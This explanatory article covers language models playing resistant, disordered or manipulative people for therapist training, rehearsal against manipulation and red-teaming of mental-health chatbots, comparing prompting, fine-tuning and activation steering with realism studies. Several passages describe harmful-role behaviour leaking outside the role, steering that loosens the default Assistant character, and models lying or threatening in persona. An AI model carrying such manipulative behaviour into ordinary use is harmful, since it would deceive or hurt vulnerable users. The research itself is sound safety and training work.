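# Language models that play disordered, hostile or manipulative people in clinical and safety training

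## What are these simulations, and why are they wanted?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. With suitable instructions, it can write the lines of a persona, a character with traits and a way of speaking. Teachers, researchers and AI companies now have models play people who are hard to deal with, such as a suicidal student, a client who resents being in therapy, an abusive partner or a con artist. These simulated people are called difficult personas here. Therapists and police officers practice on them, members of the public can rehearse against them, and developers use them to test how a chatbot treats someone in trouble. These uses all involve getting a model to behave badly on purpose, and researchers are still working out whether the bad behavior stays inside the role.

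In an invented example, a trainee counselor asks her new client what brought him in. "My wife made the appointment," he says. She asks how things are at home. "Fine. Busy." She tries reflecting his mood, saying it sounds as though coming wasn't his idea, and he asks how long the session lasts. When she asks about his sleep, he tells her that everyone his age sleeps badly and wonders aloud whether she is old enough to have children. After ten minutes, she has learned almost nothing and has started filling the silences with advice. Because the client is played by a language model, she can stop, read the transcript and try again with the same client.

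The behavior she encountered is called resistance. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which describes a method for building less cooperative simulated clients, follows the counseling literature in defining resistance as behavior that avoids or reduces the disclosure a counselor asks for, because disclosing causes discomfort or anxiety. Almost every client shows some, so a trainee who has practiced only on clients who talk openly will first meet it in someone who actually needs help.

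### The human version and its limits

Medical schools have hired people to play patients since the 1960s. *Standardized Patients in Clinical Psychology and Psychotherapy* (Kühne, Ay and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 41 publications on the practice in mental health. In that older literature, a "simulated patient" is a layperson trained in the role, and a "standardized patient" also gives every student the same responses so that an examiner can compare students fairly. Researchers who work with language models have since adopted the word "simulated". From here on, a standardized patient is always a human actor, and a simulated patient is a language model playing a patient or therapy client.

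The argument for using actors is that students can know what to do without being able to do it. A much-cited scheme by the medical educator George Miller has four levels: a student knows something, knows how to apply it, shows how under observation, and finally does it in routine work. Written exams test the lower levels. Actors let a school observe the third without exposing real patients to students' mistakes. They can also present situations that are too rare to wait for. Psychotherapy was late to start using actors. *Standardized patients in psychotherapy training and clinical supervision*, a trial protocol from 2020, describes a field that had only recently begun to see their advantages and whose research still relied mostly on small samples and participants' own opinions.

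The usual complaint about hiring actors is the cost, though the figures vary a lot. *Design, delivery, implementation, and evaluation of simulated clinical placements*, a scoping review, cites one estimate of 300 to 400 Australian dollars per case for the actors, and puts the average cost of developing a scenario at about 1,700. *Manikins versus simulated patients in emergency medicine training* reports a much lower cost of €22.50 per student, based on 54 hours of acting at €15 an hour for a course of 36 students. But those students worked in groups of six, and each group got nine hours with an actor. Repetition is arguably a bigger obstacle than the wage, because every further attempt by every student needs another hour of somebody's time, plus a room and staff. According to *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*, psychiatry programs therefore tend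 to save their standardized patients for major assessments and special events, so residents seldom get to fail and try again.

Actors also cover a limited range. Kühne and colleagues found that psychosis and mania are especially hard to portray, and Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, note that a pool of actors cannot match the social diversity of real patients. Some actors overplay symptoms and others underplay them. Fatigue also affects performances. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* describes a study in which actors playing the parents and grandparents of a speech-delayed child became less reliable as the emotional workload tired them. *Simulation Training in Psychiatry for Medical Education* notes that a slightly caricatured patient, without the ambivalence of a real one, can seem authentic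 to a student but false to an experienced psychiatrist. This warning also applies to language models, which students often rate.

Playing distress can also cause the actor stress, stir up their own history and leave some people struggling to get out of the role. Participants in *Experiences of simulated patients in clinical skills laboratory* described tiredness and agitation after difficult scenarios. These effects seem mostly to pass within days, so they are more a reason for breaks and debriefing than for stopping, but they do limit how many times a school can decently ask someone to play a suicidal patient in one afternoon.

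The cheap alternative is for students to play patients for each other. Carlos Castañeda, who teaches counseling in Texas, says in OpenAI's *Practice before the stakes are real* that classmates may know the framework too well, or hold back from raising a complicated concern. In Doyle Srader's conflict resolution classes at Bushnell University, students laugh nervously and end up managing the performance, so they never get to the de-escalation.

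### Three uses

Training professionals is the use closest to the standardized patient. In a typical setup, Castañeda gives ChatGPT a client profile and a list of facts it may disclose. Undergraduates start with cases of homesickness or academic stress, and graduate students get ambiguous cases with diagnostic questions. Saying "simulation over" ends the role-play and brings up feedback, but Castañeda reads the transcript and assigns the grade himself. This account comes from the company that sells ChatGPT and includes no measurements of learning, though trials have begun to measure it.

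A second use is preparing ordinary people to resist manipulation. Someone might rehearse refusing a caller who claims to be from the bank, or telling a controlling partner that the answer is still no. Few people could hire an actor for that. Srader's classroom exercise is similar. His students argue with ChatGPT's voice mode over real domestic disputes, such as a husband wanting his wife's siblings to stop using his toothbrush, and Srader can instruct the character to become defensive or verbally aggressive. Privacy is much of the appeal, but it also means that someone practicing alone at home has no supervisor. The persona is also trying to manipulate the user directly, which a simulated therapy client who resists treatment mostly doesn't do.

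The third use, red-teaming, involves no trainee. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before users do, and for a chatbot that offers emotional support, the attack can be a conversation with a simulated user in crisis. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that ordinary red-teaming misses the worst cases because it mostly checks single replies, whereas harm in therapy builds up over many turns through small invalidations and reinforced negative beliefs. They think human experts posing as patients don't solve this because the conversation does not really affect the expert. So they had simulated patients go through repeated sessions while a model kept running scores of internal states such as hopelessness. Their argument against human testers is fair, but it partly applies to simulated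 patients too, because the conversation doesn't affect them in the relevant sense either, and the hopelessness score is a prediction of what a person would feel.

Using a model instead of a human tester also has practical advantages. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* that a human tester would have to mimic symptoms for long periods while reading any harmful replies from the chatbot. The tester would also never behave exactly the same way twice, which undermines comparisons between chatbots. One of their simulated clients had taken money from his employer. Asked what he was thinking when he did it, he says it just happened. Asked what the money was for, he supposes it was "pokies", the Australian word for slot machines. Developers have adopted the approach for their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant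 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, has a section on mental health benchmarks with adversarial user simulations.

One simulator can serve more than one purpose. *SimAI* (2026) used its simulator to find chatbots giving harmful advice and endorsing delusions, and also had human evaluators rate the simulated patients for use in counselor training. Good ratings for one use don't show that a simulator is suitable for the other. A practice client has to teach skills that carry over to real people, and an unrealistic one might still do that if it makes the trainee practice the right response. A simulated user in a safety test has to trigger the same failures that real users would, in roughly the same situations.

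### Where a persona comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model learns to play these characters without anyone programming them in. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the developer has the model predict how a huge number of documents continue, such as books, news articles, forum threads and code. Predicting text about people requires some representation of people. In the paper's example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what Linda believes and what David wants. Forum arguments require the same for each participant, including the cruel and the despairing ones. The resulting base model is something like an author who can write many different characters and has no particular character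 of its own.

A base model is awkward to use, so developers train it further, in a phase called post-training. They feed it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. Safety training is the part of this phase that teaches the model to avoid harmful output. Users then interact with the Assistant persona by default. On this account, the Assistant is one more character, trained much more heavily than the others. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, but it could also explain why training a model on a harmful role might change how it behaves outside that role.

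Difficult personas are likely to be far from the default Assistant that post-training produces. There is some evidence for this in models' activations, the internal signals a model computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three openly available models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Evaluators and consultants were close to it, while ghosts, bards and tricksters were far from it. In two of the models, "narcissist" was among the roles least like the Assistant, and traits such as "bitter" and "mercurial" also fell on the side away from the Assistant.

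### Three ways to put a model in a role

Prompting is the simplest method: the developer writes the role as instructions, which the model processes along with the conversation. For *Using AI to Train Future Clinicians in Depression Assessment*, researchers wrote scripts for depressed patients that covered the diagnostic criteria and phases of suicidal thinking. They told the model to show reluctance and arranged the details so that the patient would reveal them only when asked. They also had to guard against students tricking the model into reciting the script.

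Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. It adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to input. *Beyond Compliance* first fine-tunes a model on resistant clients to counter the tendency to comply, on the grounds that prompts alone had produced only superficial difficulty.

Activation steering changes a model's internal signals, called activations, while it runs. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used the standard method. They ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on one set of prompts that brought out a trait and another that brought out its opposite or something neutral, then averaged the activations at one layer for each set. The difference between the two averages is a vector *v*. During a conversation they replaced each activation *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the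 strength. On a 100-point scale scored by another model, steering slightly beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did far worse for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Steering also roughly halved the replies' relevance to the question. It can apparently make a model more neurotic but can't supply facts such as where the patient grew up, so a steered patient probably still needs a written biography. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) applies steering to simulated patients with cognitive impairment, using vectors drawn from synthetic therapy dialogues alongside short patient profiles.

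Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights. If a teacher deletes the prompt or switches off the vector, the next conversation starts from the same model as before. A fine-tuned model uses the changed weights in every conversation, including those where nobody asked for a patient. Leakage, a change in a model's behavior outside the role, can therefore last as long as the fine-tuned model does. Prompting can also cause leakage, but only while the instructions or the role-play remain in the conversation.

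### The conflict with safety training

To play a realistic abuser, a language model has to lie, threaten and exploit weaknesses, which safety training is meant to stop it from doing. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested this conflict by having models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and found that the portrayals got worse as the characters became less moral. Models had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative traits, and often substituted plain aggression. That is nearly useless to someone practicing against a manipulator, because aggression is easier to recognize than manipulation.

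Suppression by safety training is a more convincing explanation for the villains than for over-agreeable patients, whose agreeableness may have several causes. Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAct*, criticize current simulated clients for disclosing too readily, accepting the therapist's reinterpretations and resolving their core problems in a single session. They blame thin character profiles and simulators that treat every secret as equally easy to tell, not safety training. *Beyond Compliance* points instead to a lack of authentic resistance in the text that models learn from. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* found that the models it tested underreported negative traits when the questionnaire was recognizable. The same habit could plausibly soften a simulated patient's negative traits, though the study did not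 measure that. Better writing might fix some of these causes.

Weakening whatever holds a model in its default character would make a difficult persona more convincing, but in the models Lu and colleagues studied, this is the opposite of the adjustment that makes the chatbot safer. When they pushed activations slightly away from the Assistant, the models took on other identities more fully, and when they pushed toward it, helpful and harmless behavior grew stronger.

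## How is a language model made to play a disordered or resistant patient?

The simplest way to simulate a patient is to put a page of text in the model's prompt that describes who the patient is, what is wrong with them and how they talk. More elaborate systems usually keep the page and add activation steering, fine-tuning or a program that controls which parts of the page the model receives. Developers add these mostly because the page alone tends to produce patients who are much too easy to treat.

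### The written profile

If the prompt is short, the model improvises the rest. A model told only to play a depressed woman of thirty will invent a childhood and beliefs when the therapist asks about them, and may contradict them ten minutes later. In *Deep Persona*, Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) use a far more detailed script. They interview an expert about the character and sort the answers into three layers. The outer layer holds the character's tone, mood and stated complaints. The middle layer holds material that should come out only under certain conditions, such as a past the character won't discuss before trusting the user. The inner layer holds motives the character never puts into words. If the character craves approval, the prompt tells the model to let this affect every reply but never to mention it. The script also divides the conversation into stages and can tell the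 model to write gestures in square brackets. Dror and colleagues assume that any behavior the prompt doesn't specify will drift, so they specify as much as they can.

One of their characters is Sarah, a suicidal 17-year-old, who talked with a psychologist in Hebrew for 49 turns. When the psychologist asked directly about suicidal thoughts, she replied, "What kind of question is that?" and made sustained eye contact for the first time. When the psychologist switched to English without warning, she hesitated and then followed. Sarah is a well-played character, but the people who talked to the characters had also developed them, and nobody ran the same characters from a short prompt for comparison. The statistics don't add much. Sarah's conversation was "statistically indistinguishable" from human dialogue, but that result comes from a single conversation, and the human dialogue mixed everyday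 chat with counselors' written answers to people seeking help. Patients in therapy may talk quite differently.

In *SimAI*, the prompt describes a network of thoughts, emotions and behaviors that the patient may have, joined by one-way causal links. When an event in the patient's life triggers one of these states, the state it leads to becomes more likely. The model may not skip or invent links, and it must not mention the network. The prompt marks some states as ones the patient is unaware of at first, and these can emerge only as the conversation touches on them.

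### Patient-Ψ and the cognitive case model

Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-Ψ*, borrowed the structure of their profiles from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on the distorted thoughts and beliefs that keep a person distressed. CBT therapists often summarize a client in a diagram with eight parts. Four describe the person in general:

- relevant history;
- core beliefs, such as being helpless or unlovable;
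- intermediate beliefs, the rules and assumptions that follow from the core beliefs;
- coping strategies.

The other four trace a particular episode, from the situation to the automatic thoughts it provoked, the emotions and the behavior.

Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these case models, taking ideas from summaries of real therapy transcripts. The developers put one in GPT-4's prompt along with a conversational style: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or eager to please. A trainee interviews the patient, fills in a blank diagram and compares it with the case model in the prompt, which serves as the answer key, so no supervisor has to mark the exercise.

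Twenty practitioners and 13 social work students had two sessions with Patient-Ψ and two with plain GPT-4, which was given only a general description of a depressed or anxious patient. They compared the two from −2 to 2, with positive scores favoring Patient-Ψ. Practitioners rated its resemblance to real patients at 1.3. The advantage was larger for conversational style (1.3) and emotional state (1.1) than for distorted thinking (0.6), even though distorted thinking is what the case model describes. One practitioner said that talking to plain GPT-4 felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist." Practitioners rated Patient-Ψ's training value at 1.4 and students at 1.1.

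These are all opinions after two sessions. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone got better at working out a case. Plain GPT-4 also lacked the answer key and the choice of styles, so the study can't separate the value of the case model from that of those features. The practitioners' comments also suggest that making the diagram easier to fill in can make the patient less realistic. One wanted more explicit emotion words so that trainees could identify the patient's feelings, but another, who works with people from prisons, said that such clients tend not to use those words at all.

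### Why simulated patients cooperate too much

Sabour and colleagues ran four simulators on the same case with the same simulated therapist. Patient-Ψ's client had disclosed her fear of criticism and her feeling of "walking on eggshells" by the fourth turn, and by the middle of the session she was proposing her own solutions. AnnaAgent, a 2025 system that varies the client's emotions during the conversation, produced a client who poured out her feelings and never pushed back. She eventually asked for a pause because disclosing so much had exhausted her.

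The third simulator, ConsistentMI, was also from 2025. It was built for motivational interviewing, a counseling style for people who are ambivalent about change. Its profile described a client who was not yet considering change, but the simulated client agreed with everything the therapist reflected and explained her relationship pattern with little prompting. She then ran out of things to say and kept repeating thank you and goodbye.

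Simulated patients can also recover abruptly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe simulated depressed patients who were thriving after a few turns of counseling. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless leaves them too cheerful to play depressed patients.

Cheerfulness is probably only part of the reason language models struggle to play resistant clients. If the prompt contains the client's whole profile, the model has a complete answer to almost anything the therapist asks, and developers have trained chatbots to answer questions well. Adding that the client is resistant makes the model less forthcoming, but equally so on every topic and with every therapist. Real clients may talk freely about their sleep while avoiding their childhood, and they open up more to someone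 who treats them well.

### Withholding parts of the profile

PatientAct, the simulator that Sabour and colleagues built, deals with this by keeping much of the profile away from the model until the therapist has earned it. Before the session, a language model splits the sensitive part of the profile into separate memories. Each one carries a minimum level of trust, tags for the topics that bring it up, and sometimes a flag for visible discomfort. Trouble getting out of bed needs little trust, while a childhood rejection needs a lot. The client's trust can range from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. Each turn then goes through five steps:

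1. The program matches the therapist's words against the tags. It releases relevant memories that the current trust level allows. If a flagged memory is still locked, the program signals that the therapist is close to something sensitive.
2. The model chooses one of seven emotional reactions, such as feeling understood, challenged or scared, and gives it an intensity.
3. It chooses one of eight behaviors, such as recounting events or resisting. For resistance, it also picks a form, such as saying very little, switching topics or becoming defensive.
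4. The program attaches these choices and any released memories to the therapist's message, and the model writes the reply.
5. The model assesses what the exchange did to the client's trust, which moves by 0.25 or 0.5 if it changes. An avoidant client gains trust slowly and loses it when the therapist pushes.

With this system, the client in the shared case deflected the first emotional question. At turn 7 she revealed something deeper and immediately retreated, and by turn 10 she was asking the therapist to help her understand her pattern.

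Ten people with psychology backgrounds rated 80 conversations on 5-point scales without knowing which system had produced each one. PatientAct scored 4.15 for realism, against 3.52 for Patient-Ψ, the highest-rated of the other three systems. It scored 3.82 for quality of resistance, against 3.15 for ConsistentMI, and 4.15 for pace of disclosure, against 3.65 for Patient-Ψ.

Sabour and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Putting the full profile back in the prompt cut the resistance score from 3.82 to 2.78. Keeping the separate memories but unlocking them all cut it to 2.88. This is fairly direct evidence that models overshare partly because all the material is available at once. Better profiles matter too. Patient-Ψ has no changing state, yet it did better on most measures than both older systems that have one.

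Trust still rises faster on this scale than it does in real therapy. Six slightly positive exchanges are enough to raise a client's trust from 2.5 to the maximum, unless the client's attachment style slows the increase. The tests covered only depression and anxiety, in sessions of 15 turns.

Other developers have built similar controls. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for testing AI doctors in psychiatry, has the patient recall memories topic by topic. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains medical AI in simulated clinics, sets three levels of difficulty for patients who hide or play down symptoms. At the lowest level, the patient gives up the deception after one direct question, and at the highest, the patient keeps it up over several turns. The simulator also checks each draft reply for eleven kinds of failure, including being too cooperative.

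### Tracking the patient's state and choosing the challenge

PatientAct stores trust as a number outside the conversation. Rodriguez-Juan, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *ODRA*, do the same with resistance, which they represent as a number *r* between 0 (fully cooperative) and 1 (highly resistant). After each therapist turn, the program computes

new *r* = *r* + Δ − 0.15 × (*r* − *r*₀)

where *r*₀ is the client's usual level and Δ is the model's estimate of how the therapist's words changed the client's resistance. Δ can fall no lower than −0.10 and rise no higher than +0.15, on the theory that bad moments affect people more than good ones. The last term pulls the client back toward the usual level. Depending on *r*, the program selects one of three sets of instructions, for a positive, neutral or negative attitude.

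Suppose a negative client starts at the usual *r* of 0.83. The best possible therapist turn lowers *r* to 0.73, and a second lowers it to about 0.65, just inside the neutral range. It takes nine such turns in a row to reach the positive range, and if the therapist then stops helping, the client drifts back. Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues' method, which they call steering, switches prompts and does not change the model's activations. They designed it to generate synthetic sessions for training AI therapists, and psychologists preferred these sessions to those from existing methods on 12 of 13 clinical measures.

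The estimate of Δ still depends on a language model's judgment. *PUPPET* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) relies on rules written by experts. According to *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), these rules move the patient from one mental state to another in CBT, motivational interviewing and crisis-hotline scenarios. A teacher can inspect and correct such rules, but covering more kinds of patients may mean writing many more.

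*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns which challenge to present. One component tracks the patient's emotional state and attitude to the clinician. Another chooses the next behavior from 672 combinations of seven feelings, four stances toward the clinician, eight kinds of reply and three levels of strength. The language model only puts the chosen behavior into words. It receives a hidden fact only after the clinician has met both a trust threshold and a condition specific to that fact, so it can't reveal the fact early.

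The selector is a contextual bandit, a method for learning which option works best in which circumstances. For each behavior *a* in context *c*, it computes

score(*c*, *a*) = estimated reward + α × uncertainty

and favors behaviors with high scores. The uncertainty term makes the program try options about which it has little data, and α sets how adventurous it is. The reward comes from fixed checks and a language model that rates how well the reply fits the patient and the situation. Clinicians' ratings can be added to the training later.

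Mohta and colleagues describe this as work in progress and have not yet reported results. The reward is a concern because language models have been poor judges of simulated patients. In the Patient-Ψ study, GPT-4 gave its highest realism scores to plain GPT-4, the version that practitioners found least realistic. When Sabour and colleagues removed the reaction and behavior steps from PatientAct, their AI judge preferred the reduced version on all five measures, while human raters preferred the full system on every one. A selector trained on such scores could learn to produce patients that clinicians find unrealistic.

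### Steering for graded impairment

For some conditions, the hard part is setting the severity. A trainee may need to talk to a patient with slight memory problems and later to one with severe problems, and "moderate memory loss" is a vague instruction. The steered patients in *Beyond Prompt* can have problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social cognition.

For each deficit, the developers derived the steering vector from about a thousand contrasting pairs. Some pairs consisted of an instruction to act impaired and an instruction to act healthy, and others of an impaired and a healthy answer to the same question. For example, when asked about breakfast, the healthy patient remembers oatmeal and coffee, while the impaired one suggests toast and then wonders whether that was yesterday.

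Raising the multiple of the vector gives erratic results, and too large a multiple turns the text to gibberish. The developers instead fixed the multiple at the smallest value that produced a visible deficit and varied how often the program added the vector. Each time the model generates a token (a word or piece of a word), the program adds the vector with probability *s*. At *s* = 0.2, the vector affects about a fifth of the tokens, so the patient has occasional lapses. At *s* = 0.8, the deficit appears in most of what he says.

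In conversations with human therapists, human judges identified the steered patient's intended deficit 82% of the time, compared with 70% for the best prompting method, even though that method ran on GPT-5 and the steered patient ran on Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a school to host itself. When judges ranked mild, moderate and severe versions of a patient, their rankings matched the intended order with an average score of 0.92 out of 1. However, *s* does not correspond to any clinical scale, and the judges were volunteers from the developers' research group and its colleagues, with some training in recognizing impairment. Judges also mistook memory problems for reasoning problems about a fifth of the time.

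The method can also produce abusive language. When the developers inserted the vector for poor social cognition and asked what a symbol represented, the model swore and refused to answer. They found no offensive output in their logged experiments below *s* = 0.8 but still recommend a filter.

Steering a model to play a resistant patient would be harder than steering it to play one with a memory deficit. The deficit can appear in any sentence, but resistance should depend on what the therapist has just said, and the same vector pushes the model in the same direction whoever is asking.

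### Training the client into the weights

Fine-tuning can instill depression-like or paranoid responses in a model, but ResistClient, the system in *Beyond Compliance*, is designed more narrowly to resist at the right moments. Its developers started with 1,849 Chinese counseling sessions and had a language model write a profile of each client, covering the problem, its origins and triggers, what keeps it going and what protects the person. The model then searched the sessions for places where a counselor's remark would probably touch on something sensitive for the client, and rewrote the client's reply and up to three of the following turns.

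The rewritten replies follow a scheme with five types of resistance: controlling, emotional, defensive, avoidant and compliant. Compliant resistance presumably means agreeing in order to be left alone. Resistance appears in 1,761 sessions, with at most one main episode per session. Counselors checked and corrected the labels.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on these sessions teaches the model what resistance looks like and when it tends to occur. A second stage trains it to work out the client's motive before replying. It first infers what in the client's background might make him resist, then how he is likely to feel about the counselor's latest remark, and then which type of reaction follows.

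Counselors scored sample outputs at each of these steps, and the training method compared each score with the others for the same situation:

relative score = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation

Training then made the better-scoring outputs more likely. An additional score for how well the reply matched the chosen reaction counted toward both steps, so if the model chose a defensive reaction and then wrote a friendly reply, the reward for both steps fell.

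To test the timing of resistance, the developers gave several models the counselors' lines from existing sessions and compared the models' reactions with the labeled ones. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its resistant replies that were appropriate with the share of appropriate moments at which it resisted. ResistClient scored 74.4, GPT-5.1 with a written description of the reaction types scored 61.0, and Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning scored 41.7. Fine-tuning alone raised Qwen3-8B to 68.3, so most of the gain came from the training examples and the rest from the reasoning about motives.

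GPT-5.1 resisted nearly as often as ResistClient, and the untrained Qwen3-8B resisted more often than either. At least when the prompt spells out the types of resistance, the main problem is that models resist in the wrong places, not that they resist too little. The test does favor ResistClient, because the labels come from the same dataset used to train it to resist.

In full sessions with an AI counselor, 61% of ResistClient's replies were cooperative, compared with 88% for Patient-Ψ. ConsistentMI's approach was almost as uncooperative, at 62%, but counselors found ResistClient more realistic. They rated ConsistentMI slightly higher for consistency with the profile. *Beyond Compliance* and Sabour and colleagues tested the same three older simulators for realism and ranked them in opposite orders:

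| Simulator | Realism in the ResistClient test (0–3) | Realism in the PatientAct test (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| AnnaAgent | 1.95 | 3.37 |
| ConsistentMI | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| ResistClient | 2.39 | not tested |
| PatientAct | not tested | 4.15 |

The two tests used different therapists, raters and client profiles, any of which could explain the reversal. In each test, the developers' own system won. *Beyond Compliance* also used the same four counselors to label the data, score the training outputs and judge the results, so ResistClient was trained on the judgments of the people who evaluated it. Independent tests would help, and *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) provides one for simulators of depressed patients.

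Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, to stop simulated patients from recovering within minutes. They measured consistency in three ways: whether each line fits the written profile, whether it contradicts anything the patient said earlier, and whether answers to a set of questions about the patient stay the same throughout the conversation. The third measure can detect a client with social anxiety who starts looking forward to parties. They trained on the first measure, the share of the patient's lines that a judge model rates as consistent with the profile.

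After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.6% higher on this measure in mental health conversations. The paper's headline figure of over 55% matches only the results for open-ended conversation. The choice of model also made a large difference. Without extra training, Mistral-7B scored 0.86 out of 1 as a patient and a Llama model of similar size scored 0.66.

However, consistency is a questionable goal for a simulated therapy client. PatientAct's client is supposed to change when the therapist does well. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding a model for matching its original profile can penalize this change as well as unrealistically instant cures. A trainee who responds well to a patient trained this way might see no improvement and conclude that the approach was wrong.

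### The same question put to each system

Ray, an invented client, is 52 and drives a city bus. In March a passenger collapsed and died on his route. Ray has slept badly since, and his manager has sent him to a counselor. He believes the man would have lived if Ray had stopped the bus sooner, and he has told nobody. As a boy he learned that complaining got him ignored. Ten minutes into the first session, the counselor asks what goes through his mind when he can't sleep. The replies below were written for this example and are not output from the systems.

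| Kind of system | What shapes the reply | Illustrative reply |
|---|---|---|
| Short written profile | The model has every fact and no reason to hold any back. | "I keep thinking he'd be alive if I'd stopped sooner. I've never told anyone that. I suppose I learned early on not to complain." |
| Patient-Ψ, reserved style | The facts form a case model, and the prompt asks for short answers. | "That I should've stopped sooner. That's about it." |
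| PatientAct | The guilt needs a trust level of 3.5 and Ray is at 2.5. He feels scared and changes the subject. | "Not much. The heating comes on at four and the pipes bang. I need to get someone in." |
| Learned choice of challenge | The program picks irritation, distrust and a question in return, at medium strength. The model has not received the guilt. | "Is this going in a report? Only my manager asked me the same thing." |
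| Activation steering | This version of Ray also has moderate memory problems. | "It's the bus, mostly. The 14. Or was I on the 40 by then? Sorry, what did you ask me?" |
| ResistClient | Ray expects blame, the question comes close to it, and the model chooses a defensive reaction. | "I came because I was told to. I sleep when I'm tired, same as anybody." |
| Training for consistency | The counselor repeats the question after forty sympathetic turns, when an untrained model might have Ray sleeping soundly. | "Same as before. I'm back on the bus." |

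The first reply leaves the counselor little to find out. With PatientAct's version of Ray, she has to notice that he answered her question about his thoughts by talking about the pipes.

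## How closely do simulated patients resemble real ones?

When researchers call a simulated patient realistic, they may mean any of four things:

- experts who talk to the patient or read the transcript find it lifelike;
- the patient shows the symptoms its developer specified, at the specified severity;
- the patient stays the same through a long conversation and from one session to the next;
- a group of simulated patients varies as much as a group of real ones.

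Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a simulated patient would pass the others. A psychiatrist might find a patient lifelike even though the model is portraying severe depression and the profile calls for mild depression. If the model does this in fifty sessions, the portrayal is stable but still has the wrong severity. Even a patient with the right severity every time could belong to a set of thirty who all use the same phrases and cheer up at the same point, which an interviewer who met only one of them would not notice.

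### What experts notice

Most developers rely on expert impressions. *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Mayo Clinic, examines how far such impressions can be trusted. The simulated patients had a chronic cough or diabetes, not a mental illness, though some were anxious and pushed for more tests. Two investigators played the clinician in 48 text conversations, and a language model played both sides in another 12. Three physicians then rated all 60 from 1 to 6 without knowing which version of the case they were reading. GPT-4 Turbo, which had written most of the patients' lines, rated them too.

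The physicians rated the conversations 4.7 for overall authenticity, and the model rated them 5.2. The physicians gave 4.6 for how human the patient sounded, and the model gave 5.6. GPT-4 also misjudged realism in the Patient-Ψ study. A developer who uses a model to grade realism will probably get scores that are too high.

The physicians' scores were also unreliable. The reproducibility of a single overall rating was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. Cook and colleagues suspect that much of the inconsistency came from the model, which could play the same case noticeably differently the second time. The three raters were the study's own investigators.

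The physicians' notes on what went wrong are more useful than their scores. They marked the simulated patient as wordy or odd in vocabulary in 52% of ratings, too agreeable in 31%, and too easily persuaded in 19%. In 18%, the patient showed no confusion or offense when the clinician used jargon or asked bad questions. These were older models, but some of the complaints recur elsewhere. *AI simulated clinical consultations* found that patients played by ChatGPT were repetitive and wordy and could not convey a real patient's hesitation. Human patients and clinicians also assessed the conversations differently, so a simulator's realism score may depend on which group rates it.

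### Symptoms that come out too severe

*Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated patients against their specifications using the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). A clinician interviews the patient and scores ten symptoms, such as sadness, poor sleep and suicidal thoughts, from 0 to 6 each, for a total of up to 60. Drug trials use the total to judge whether a treatment works, so raters need a lot of practice.

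The developers chose a score for every symptom, turned the scores into descriptions of behavior and put both in the prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which spoke through a synthetic voice. Five experienced raters each interviewed the same four simulated patients, whose specified total scores ranged from 14 to 39. In 19 of the 20 interviews, the rater found the patient's language natural. The raters also agreed closely. Their reliability was 0.90, compared with 0.93 in an earlier study that used the same interview guide with human patients. Because there were only four simulated patients, the true reliability could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.99.

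However, the raters tended to score the patients as more depressed than their profiles specified. They scored each symptom a little over half a point too high on average, which over ten symptoms added up to a mean absolute error of 5.80 points in the total.

Clinicians commonly treat totals of 7 to 19 as mild depression, 20 to 34 as moderate and higher totals as severe. An error of 5.80 would move the mildest patient in the study from 14 to about 20, the bottom of the moderate range, and a patient at 30 into the severe range. Severity affects whether a doctor suggests medication or waits, and many trials admit only people above a minimum score. Antidepressants typically beat placebo by only a few points on this scale, so a six-point variation in a rater's scores could hide the effect of a working drug.

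Bossio Botero and colleagues can't tell whether the model exaggerated the symptoms or the raters scored them too high. They did not check the raters' scoring against a common standard beforehand. The realism ratings may also be inflated, because the raters came from the researchers' own professional network.

### The same wrong score every time

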